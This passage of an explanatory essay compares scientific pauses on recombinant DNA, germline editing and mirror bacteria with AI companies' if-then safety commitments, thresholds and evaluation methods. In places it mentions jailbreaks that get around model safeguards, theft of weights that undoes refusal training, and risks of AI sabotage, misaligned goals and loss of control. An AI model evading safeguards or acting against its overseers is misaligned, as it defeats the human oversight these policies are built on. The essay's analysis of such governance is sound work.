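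The eleven biologists formed a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Paul Berg of Stanford. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) pointed out that *E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. The committee asked for a halt to two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Researchers could still splice other animal DNA into bacteria, though the committee warned them not to do so lightly.

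The halt was to last until scientists either had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The end of the letter set a weaker condition, requiring researchers only to attempt an evaluation and reach "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The committee did not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met. It asked for an international meeting early the next year, and it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.

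This pause restricted scientists at once, unlike the 14-day limit on embryo research. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some researchers had already asked for vectors to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up two years earlier. Berg was "really shocked". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim is hard to prove, but the field was small and researchers relied on colleagues for materials. They also had to wait only seven months for the meeting.

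### From a halt to graded precautions

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported their agreement that most work on recombinant DNA should go ahead if the precautions matched the risk. They sorted experiments into four levels of precaution, ranging from laboratory coats and no eating at the bench to air locks, filtered exhaust air and a shower on the way out.

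Scientists still had to put off three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria whose spliced DNA could make harmful products. The organisers admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to revise them in both directions.

The meeting's most useful idea was to make the bacteria part of the containment. The geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed turning the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a weak mutant that would quickly die if it escaped, and he volunteered to build it, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*. Participants thought such hosts could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They also insisted that anyone relying on a weakened host test it rigorously first.

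The NIH turned this plan into detailed rules, which took effect on 23 June 1976. It described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976). The rules graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and bacterial hosts from EK1 to EK3 (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). EK1 meant ordinary *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut, used with approved vectors. EK2 required a weakened system that had passed laboratory tests. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

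The table shows the rules for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up an organism's whole DNA and splice in the mixture of fragments. These experiments seemed riskier than inserting one known gene, because nobody could be sure what was in the mixture.

| Source of the foreign DNA | Required containment | Could the work start with ordinary K-12? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 | Yes |
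| Most plants | P2 and EK1 | Yes |
| Adult frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 | No |
| Birds and most mammals | P3 and EK2 | No |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 | No |

Each experiment now had its own conditions for going ahead. A researcher who wanted to splice mouse DNA needed a P3 laboratory and a host that did not exist when Asilomar ended. Researchers could also lower the requirements by learning more about the DNA. If they purified a fragment of bird DNA to 99 per cent and showed that it carried no harmful genes, they could use either a laboratory or a host one containment level lower.

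The NIH deferred some experiments regardless of containment because it thought a failure would be too serious. These now included making plant diseases more virulent and deliberately releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment.

### A bacterium built to die

A host and its vector qualified as EK2 only if no more than one in 100 million bacteria could preserve the spliced DNA outside special laboratory conditions. The same figure appears in NIH's *Appendix I*, a later version of the rules. Singer describes a typical laboratory accident as involving a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 escaped, the chance that even one would preserve the spliced DNA was at most about one in 100,000. But ten litres of culture at a billion bacteria per millilitre contain ten trillion bacteria, so a host that only just met the limit could leave 100,000 survivors. This helps explain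 why the NIH limited volumes and required safe laboratories as well as weak bacteria.

Curtiss's strain, chi1776, could not make some of the substances it needed to live. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, a review of biological safety systems, lists diaminopimelic acid, which bacteria use to build their cell walls, and either thymine or thymidine, which they use to make DNA. Researchers could add these to a dish, but an escaped bacterium would have to find them.

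Whoever built such a system had to submit detailed data to the NIH's advisory committee, which made a recommendation to the NIH director. Only the director could certify the system. By January 1977 he had certified chi1776 for use with either of two vectors, and had also certified one weakened virus. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system, so scientists could do shotgun experiments with primate DNA only in one of the few P4 laboratories.

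Curtiss, who built the safeguard, sat on the advisory committee that recommended whether to accept it. This mattered less because the standard was numerical and published, so other scientists could repeat the tests. Scientists continued to test the strain after its approval. Alexander, Alexander and Curtiss (1980), in *Bactericidal activity of human serum against Escherichia coli chi1776*, found that blood serum from both healthy and ill people readily killed it. They tested this because some laboratories were near hospitals with vulnerable patients.

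### Why the rules were relaxed

The weakened strain let researchers start, but they soon concluded that they needed it less. By late 1977 infectious disease specialists broadly agreed that a fragment of foreign DNA could not turn the enfeebled K-12 strain into a pathogen, or even into a normal inhabitant of the human gut. Berg reassessed the risk and opposed a bill in Congress to regulate the research. Curtiss also came to see experiments with K-12 as harmless and asked for looser rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's description of one of his letters.

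In January 1979 the NIH greatly reduced the precautions for work with the K-12 strain of *E. coli*, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary on the exemption of E. coli*. The advisory committee voted that September to exempt most such work. The exemption still applies, and the University of Utah tells its researchers that most experiments with K-12 need no committee review.

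One member of the advisory committee, a Harvard microbiologist, objected in December 1979 that the evidence did not support the exemption. He argued that disabled strains had survived in people at higher levels than expected, and that nobody had tested whether they passed genes to the anaerobic bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. He also complained that scientists had organised a letter-writing campaign and that each exemption led to pressure for the next.

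The 1974 condition could be met either by evaluating the hazards better or by finding better ways to stop them spreading. The biologists met the second part first, by building a safer host. They worked with it while they studied the hazards, and then decided that ordinary K-12 was safe enough. They could do this because the experiments that produced the evidence were small and the NIH could tighten the rules again. The objections of 1979 show that the test for relaxing the rules was looser than the test for chi1776, which set a numerical limit on how many bacteria could survive, because no number defined how much evidence would justify an exemption.

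### "Unless and until" for inherited genes

Most gene therapies change cells in one patient's body. Germline editing changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the person who develops from it can pass the change on to their children. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise editing tool introduced in 2012, made this practical. In 2015 Chinese scientists reported that they had edited human embryos that could not develop into babies.

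That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratories can work on the first condition, but the organisers gave no number, procedure or judge for deciding when society had agreed.

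In 2017 a committee of the US national academies said that clinical trials of inherited gene editing might be permissible after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. Parents would need to have no reasonable alternative, and researchers could correct only genes that cause serious disease or strongly predispose people to it. The committee wanted continuing public involvement but, unlike the 2015 statement, did not make broad consensus a precondition. Its criteria were stricter about which patients could qualify but easier to meet as a whole, because regulators could apply them without waiting for society to agree.

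In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used CRISPR on embryos that became twin girls. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a healthy gene. Their father carried the virus, but clinics already had a safe way to prevent him from passing it on, so the experiment failed even the more permissive test of 2017. A third child was born later. The summit's organisers had no power to punish him. A Chinese court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, and he spent three years in prison, as NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy* (2026) recounts.

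The births prompted others to propose firmer arrangements. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium on pregnancies from edited embryos. They suggested a fixed term of perhaps five years, after which each country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted internationally and established that its own society broadly agreed. They did not specify how to measure that agreement.

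In 2020, an international commission convened by the US academies and Britain's Royal Society said nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make the intended change in human embryos without causing others. It set out a "translational pathway" of steps from laboratory work to the first patients and the long-term study of their children. It said the first uses should be for serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child of their own by other means. The commission left each country to decide whether to allow such uses, and recommended an international panel to judge the science.

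The organisers of a third summit, held in London in March 2023, still found germline editing unacceptable because neither safety standards nor oversight systems were in place. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene- and cell-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on the practice. A fixed-term pledge can expire before anyone has solved the problem that led to it, as the first ban on dropping bombs from balloons did.

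### Companies enter the field

Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that in 2025 journalists identified three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that were interested in editing embryos and might eventually want to use them in pregnancies. That June, about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, for a conference on human genetic engineering. The organisers wanted to introduce investors to companies and scientists to entrepreneurs. Some attendees hoped to make people smarter or stronger as well as to prevent disease.

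Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie launched Origin Genomics in New York. When NPR visited in September, the company's scientists were taking stem cells from donated embryos and testing which editing tools could correct mutations. Origin Genomics says it is focused solely on research and will advance "only when safety thresholds are met". In its launch announcement, the company promises independent ethical review of the research, but gives no figures for the thresholds and does not say who will decide whether it has met them.

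Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026) reports that Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The companies claim that embryo editing could cost as little as $5,000 if the law changed. Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, which relays British and American press reports, says Preventive has considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before it considers clinical trials.

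Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo remains illegal in the United States. Since the end of 2015, Congress has used its spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so. These companies are therefore working within the law while hoping that legislators will loosen it.

### Why the two pauses worked differently

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1980 | Inherited gene editing, 2015–2026 |
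|---|---|---|
| Who could proceed | A small number of specialised laboratories, later joined by drug companies | Any team with skills in gene editing and IVF, including private startups |
| Control by funders | Strong in universities, since the rules applied to NIH grants | Weak in the United States, where private investors pay for much of the work |
| Could anyone test the release condition? | For the weakened host, yes; for the later exemptions, only partly | Safety, in part; social agreement has no accepted measure |
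| Who judged it | The NIH director, on a committee's advice | Nobody named in 2015; in practice, national governments |

Funding conditions explain much of the difference. NIH applicants had to describe the hazards and precautions, and a committee at their institution had to certify the facilities. The scientists who reviewed the grant then checked that judgement. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency had also said that the rules would apply to researchers they funded. Companies remained free to ignore the rules. Some cooperated, and the drug company Abbott planned to use Curtiss's strain in some of its first experiments, according to *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977).

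The NIH enforced the recombinant DNA rules most effectively through its power to withdraw grants. The federal government has much less influence over embryo editing because Congress, through the Dickey Amendment, refuses to fund such work, so scientists have no federal grant for it to lose.

Evidence of safety is also harder to collect for edited embryos than it was for chi1776. Researchers could test chi1776 in conditions that favored its survival and count the bacteria that survived. An edited embryo may be a *mosaic*, in which some cells carry the intended change and others do not, so testing a few cells cannot show that the rest are safe. Testing every cell destroys the embryo. Even after a perfect laboratory result, doctors would have to wait decades to learn how the change affected a person's health, and longer to learn how it affected that person's children.

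### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses just one form of each, such as left-handed building blocks in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can make many of the opposite forms. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these opposite forms and would be able to reproduce.

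In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making a mirror bacterium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes their 299-page technical report and notes that several of the scientists had previously considered mirror organisms a long-term goal. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists estimated that such an organism was at least ten years away. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years.

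The danger is uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. It would find fewer usable nutrients, for example. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language account of the debate on kz24.news, cites British scientific advisers who noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

Under the release condition in the same account, nobody should create mirror bacteria until there is convincing evidence that they are safe. The proposal is therefore formally an until-pledge, although it also covers something nobody can do yet. The condition is much harder to meet than the one set in 1974, because biologists learned that K-12 was safe by working with it, whereas the most direct evidence about a mirror bacterium would come from making one. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to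 individual mirror molecules, but this may tell them little about how a whole organism would behave in soil or in a lung.

Better containment might not satisfy the condition either. *Mirror Life*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, argues that once a viable organism exists, the knowledge to reproduce it could spread too quickly to contain. A weakened strain like chi1776 would not solve that problem, because someone else could use the same knowledge to build a stronger one. RAND therefore rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing its harms as they appear.

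The warning has been followed mostly by further advice and proposals. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international research community has taken up the subject. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore that September. RAND researchers published a strategy in July that urges the United States to start with China and other scientific powers, as summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They recommend openness because the materials and skills are too widely available for secrecy to work. *The Economist* urged countries in 2026 to agree not to fund mirror organisms and to monitor orders for unusual ingredients, which suggests that funders had not yet made such a general commitment.

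For now, most researchers give up little by pledging not to make mirror bacteria. By the scientists' own estimate, someone who promised in December 2024 not to make one for ten years would probably not have been able to do so in that time anyway. Most researchers also have little to gain from breaking the promise. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. The scientists who had hoped to build such a cell have given up more. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds wide agreement among experts that nobody should build one, but adds that preventing it is proving difficult.

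One difficulty is deciding how much of the work toward mirror life to ban. A ban on only the finished organism would require little sacrifice because it would allow useful chemistry to continue, much as the ban on blinding lasers allowed other military lasers. But scientists might then build most of the parts for good reasons, leaving little work for someone who wanted to break the ban. Banning some of the parts would leave more work to do, but chemists would have to give up useful research now and would be less willing to sign.

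### Did scientists regulate themselves to avoid a law?

*Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the wider implications of the 1975 meeting remain controversial. Critics say that biologists restrained themselves to prevent legislation. The people who wanted to do the experiments defined the danger, chose most of the participants and concentrated on containment, a problem they knew how to solve. They paid less attention to whether anyone should be able to splice genes at all, or to the technique's use in weapons. When Congress considered binding rules in 1977, leading scientists opposed them, and no national law extended the NIH's rules to private companies.

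Defenders reply that the biologists raised the alarm themselves and stopped experiments they could have done. The NIH also went beyond what the biologists had asked for. It held a public hearing, took advice from people in law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental protection, and adopted rules stricter than those of Asilomar. After 1978 it revised them about every three months, far more often than legislators usually amend a statute. If Congress had written the fears of 1974 into law, researchers might have had to follow unnecessary precautions for years.

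The defence is persuasive about the pause itself, which delayed work that scientists wanted to do. It is weaker about the later exemptions, because many of those who judged the evidence also stood to benefit, and it does not explain why compliance should have been voluntary for companies. The NIH had enough control over university laboratories to make up for much of this. No funder has comparable control over everyone who might one day build a mirror bacterium. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists who fear one have been pressing for the research to be banned or heavily restricted by law. Few laboratories would lose anything by accepting a ban now.

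## How AI developers write if-then commitments

Each AI company writes its own commitment, usually judges for itself whether it has complied, and earns money from the models the commitment might hold back. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 left the detailed rules to the agency that funded them, but AI companies have no such funder.

### From METR's idea to the Seoul commitments

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on the graded precautions that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to Williams and Freund, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before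 reaching the next level.

Holden Karnofsky advocated if-then commitments. He worked with METR on the idea and privately encouraged companies to adopt such policies. In 2024 he wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer to explain the idea to a wider audience, and the primer discusses its weaknesses at length. A second Carnegie paper later that year proposed further capabilities to watch for.

Karnofsky said he wanted to prepare for catastrophic risks "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology", by requiring expensive safeguards only for models that needed them. He also saw the commitments as a compromise between people who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them late or never. The first group can sign because it expects strong safeguards before long, and the second because it expects to pay for little more than testing. In the signing model, the two groups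 disagree about *q*, the chance that the capability arrives.

He did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. Companies would try them out for a year or two, and then auditors and standards bodies would become more involved. Governments could eventually turn whatever had worked into regulation, which he wrote should be stricter than what the companies would choose for themselves.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their policies.

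In the Seoul commitments, companies mostly promised to write more specific commitments later, and each company chose its own thresholds. The thresholds applied to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company could build a very dangerous model and still comply if it guarded the model well enough.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy had none of these three elements, so it was not an if-then commitment in the sense used here.

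### The biological-weapons clause, part by part

Karnofsky's worked example shows the parts of an if-then clause clearly, because he wrote it without a company's commercial and legal concerns. It starts with a specific threat. Few people know how to make a biological or chemical weapon, and even fewer of them want to. But an expert might coach a novice remotely by exchanging messages, photographs and video. If a model could do this as well as an expert, any terrorist with access to it would have an adviser. The danger also depends on factors outside the model, since tight controls on materials such as made-to-order DNA might stop even a well-advised novice.

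The capability threshold defines this threat in terms that testers can check. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Anthropic's threshold is less exact. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. The 2025 version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current one covers only chemical and biological weapons.

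Companies also need a baseline, because a model adds danger only if it helps more than what people already have. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. A rival's new release cannot change either baseline. Meta counts what its model would "uniquely enable", according to the extracts that METR reproduces. If a rival released an equally dangerous model, Meta could therefore argue that its own no longer crossed the threshold.

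The ideal test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon would ask novices to try, some with the model and some without, and compare the results. Since nobody can safely do this, developers mostly give models easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks probably cannot give that help, but one that passes may not be able to either. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each set.

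The clause then requires safeguards against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights, since a thief could undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Karnofsky defines both by their results. A determined user must reliably fail to get the advice, and it must be highly unlikely that a terrorist group could steal the weights. Anthropic instead refers to its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. These include filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find *jailbreaks*, or ways around the safeguards.

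Safeguards are due when a model gains the dangerous ability, not on a set date, so a developer that makes faster progress has less time to prepare them. In Karnofsky's example, a developer whose safeguards are late is not allowed to deploy the model or even store it, because even an unreleased model can be stolen. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development as soon as it saw warning signs. Google DeepMind's 2024 policy was more lenient. It let the company put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests, so the company could sometimes improve its tests instead of pausing.

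At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the risk report only when a major factor in the decision to proceed is *marginal risk*, the risk a developer adds to the risk others already create.

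The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The policy does not require a waiting period of the kind Kydland and Prescott suggested, so the people under the most pressure to release a model can start changing a rule that blocks its release.

### What the clause requires as a model improves

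OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a biological threat without human help. Anthropic's two thresholds are similar. A model reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit, and if the resulting weapon could cause harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse.

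| Stage | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives novices little help with a known weapon | Keep testing | Keep testing and publish a risk report every three to six months |
| It helps novices make a known weapon | Secure it during development; add safeguards against misuse before release | Keep protections at least as strong as the existing ones |
| It helps skilled teams make a new weapon | Have safeguards in place during development, whether or not a release is planned | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and alert policymakers to the most worrying threats |
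| Safeguards are not ready | No release; at the Critical level, halt development too | Report the departure from the plan; no automatic delay |

OpenAI's duties become much stricter between the second and third stages. Anthropic's change less, because its strictest standards have been recommendations to the whole industry since its February 2026 rewrite. For a model that could help create new weapons, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. This would probably mean security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights. Anthropic aims to promote this standard but says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally.

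### Five companies' policies compared

Anthropic's July 2026 edition was still current on 12 November, when Zinner (2026) examined it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on how its practices fit new legal requirements, it said its 2025 framework remained the foundation of its approach. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table covers the editions that METR compared in December 2025.

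| Company | Dangerous abilities covered | Promise to delay | Who decides | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Development and deployment, but only for the most advanced models and in two competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The promise to delay depends on rivals' progress or safety |
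| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Deployment at High; development too at Critical | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | May relax safeguards if a rival has released a similar model |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misaligned goals | Development and deployment | Internal governance bodies | Notes that some safeguards do much less good unless rivals adopt them too |
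| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Development and deployment | A leadership team | Counts only what its model uniquely enables |
| xAI | Misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Deployment only | The company | None known |

A promise that covers only deployment still lets a company train and use a dangerous model internally, where thieves may steal it or the model itself may cause harm. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, while the other four companies all cover that danger.

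Anthropic and OpenAI both take rivals into account, but in opposite ways. OpenAI's policy imposes a duty that the company may relax in response to a rival's conduct. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Outsiders can at least check whether a rival has released a model. Karnofsky suggested a broader escape clause, which would free a developer from its commitments as soon as someone who was not following them came close to building a more capable model.

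Anthropic's policy requires the company to delay in only two competitive situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as advanced as its own, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, it must delay until it matches them. Anthropic does not promise to delay if even one close competitor lacks such measures, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

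The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because OpenAI's duty then continues while Anthropic's never begins. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know whether either situation applies.

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The company announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed it.

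### Until-pledges about AI

Some AI commitments set a condition for lifting a restriction rather than for imposing one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

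These conditions closely resemble the 2015 ones for inherited gene editing, and neither set names anyone to decide when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. The 2025 statement is also weaker than the 1974 pause on gene splicing, because Berg and his colleagues were giving up their own experiments, while most people who signed the 2025 statement do not build frontier models and were demanding that others stop.

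In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not get ahead. He believes that developers can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He does want the industry to slow down, and he proposes laws that would require it to.

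Anthropic has also made a narrower pledge that applies until certain conditions are met. On 26 February 2026, during a dispute with the US Department of War, Amodei said the company would not let the department use Claude to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. He did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical to national defence, but he said today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them without endangering soldiers and civilians. He added that the weapons would need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable.

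In the same statement, Amodei refused to support mass surveillance of Americans because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. Better technology would not remove that objection, so this refusal is more like the embryo limit. His refusal on weapons would lose its stated basis if models became reliable enough, but he did not say what error rate would satisfy him or who would measure it.

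This pledge restricted Anthropic immediately, just as California's ban restricted the state's utilities. One of Anthropic's customers wanted fewer restrictions and, according to Amodei, had threatened to stop using its models. Anthropic could help meet the condition for lifting the restriction by making its models more reliable, though the guardrails would depend partly on the government.

### Were the highest safeguards left blank?

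Critics object that companies promised strong protection against the most dangerous models without saying what that protection would be. Anthropic's original policy addressed this by promising to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company developed models at the level below. Anthropic dropped that commitment in March 2025, two months before it released Claude Opus 4, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into levels.

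Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argues that Anthropic released a model it classified as risky without meeting a requirement it had earlier promised to meet. The release did not breach the policy then in force, because Anthropic had already removed the requirement, but anyone who had relied on the 2023 version did not get the definitions it promised. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic's web page of policy versions did not highlight the removal, although a marked-up document linked from the page discussed it.

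AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively judges the 2025 edition better than the previous one, but criticizes its sections on safeguards because they generally do not say how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI could therefore install every type of safeguard on its list and still leave people unsure whether it had kept its promise.

The companies' best defence is that nobody could have written a useful list of controls so early. Karnofsky called the approach "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid and prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue about the remaining risk.

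Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to be precise, and the company admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic will consider the threshold met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress because of automation. In its example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improved threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July it changed the definition again, so that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only keeping progress from slowing.

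This defence is more convincing for methods than for results. In 1976 the NIH did not know how to build a safe bacterium, but its numerical limit still gave Roy Curtiss a fixed target to meet. AI safeguards are harder to measure because attackers, unlike bacteria, can deliberately work around them. Even so, Anthropic has described the results it thinks the whole industry should achieve against the most dangerous models. It was unwilling to promise those results alone because of competition, not because it didn't know what to promise.

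Anthropic sets more exact targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but calls them public goals, not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system and comparing its results with those of reward programmes run between April and September. Anthropic was therefore able to specify a demanding result in February and reach it within the year, though it assessed its own success.

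When standards are flexible, it matters more who judges whether a developer has met them. Anthropic accepts that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good safety argument, and says the best solution would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Its own policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that outside researchers would need to assess the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

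## How anyone establishes that a dangerous capability is absent

An if-then commitment requires little beyond testing as long as the developer can say that its models lack the dangerous ability. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The company's threshold for automated research was a doubling, so its duties depended on whether an uncertain number was slightly below or above 2. Outside evaluators then spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Their benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a range that extended well past 2.

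### Ways to argue that an ability is missing

The easiest evidence to gather comes from proxy tests, which measure an easier skill that the dangerous task would require. If making a weapon requires fixing failed laboratory procedures, a model that can't fix them can't coach a novice through the whole job. This reasoning works only while models fail the test. Once they score near the maximum, evaluators call the test *saturated*, because it no longer distinguishes a model that has just acquired the skill from one that is far beyond it. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by then. Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but with less confidence than before.

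In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model, as an attacker would, and judge how useful the answers are. They can follow up on a promising reply, which a fixed test doesn't allow. The result depends on who the experts are and how long they have. An expert may also fill a gap in the model's advice without noticing that the gap would have stopped a beginner.

A human uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, then compares their results. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, a model crosses the threshold if it gives a novice more than a 10 per cent chance of success. To rule out a 10 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need 29 people to use the model and all of them to fail (0.9 to the power of 29 is about 0.05). If only ten people used the model and all failed,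 the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the same confidence level.

Because none of these methods is exact, a developer can add a safety margin by setting its threshold for action below the level of ability it considers dangerous. The margin has to cover any progress made before the next test. If models start to improve 1.9 times as fast, a six-month margin lasts a little over three months.

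### Why a failed test is weak evidence

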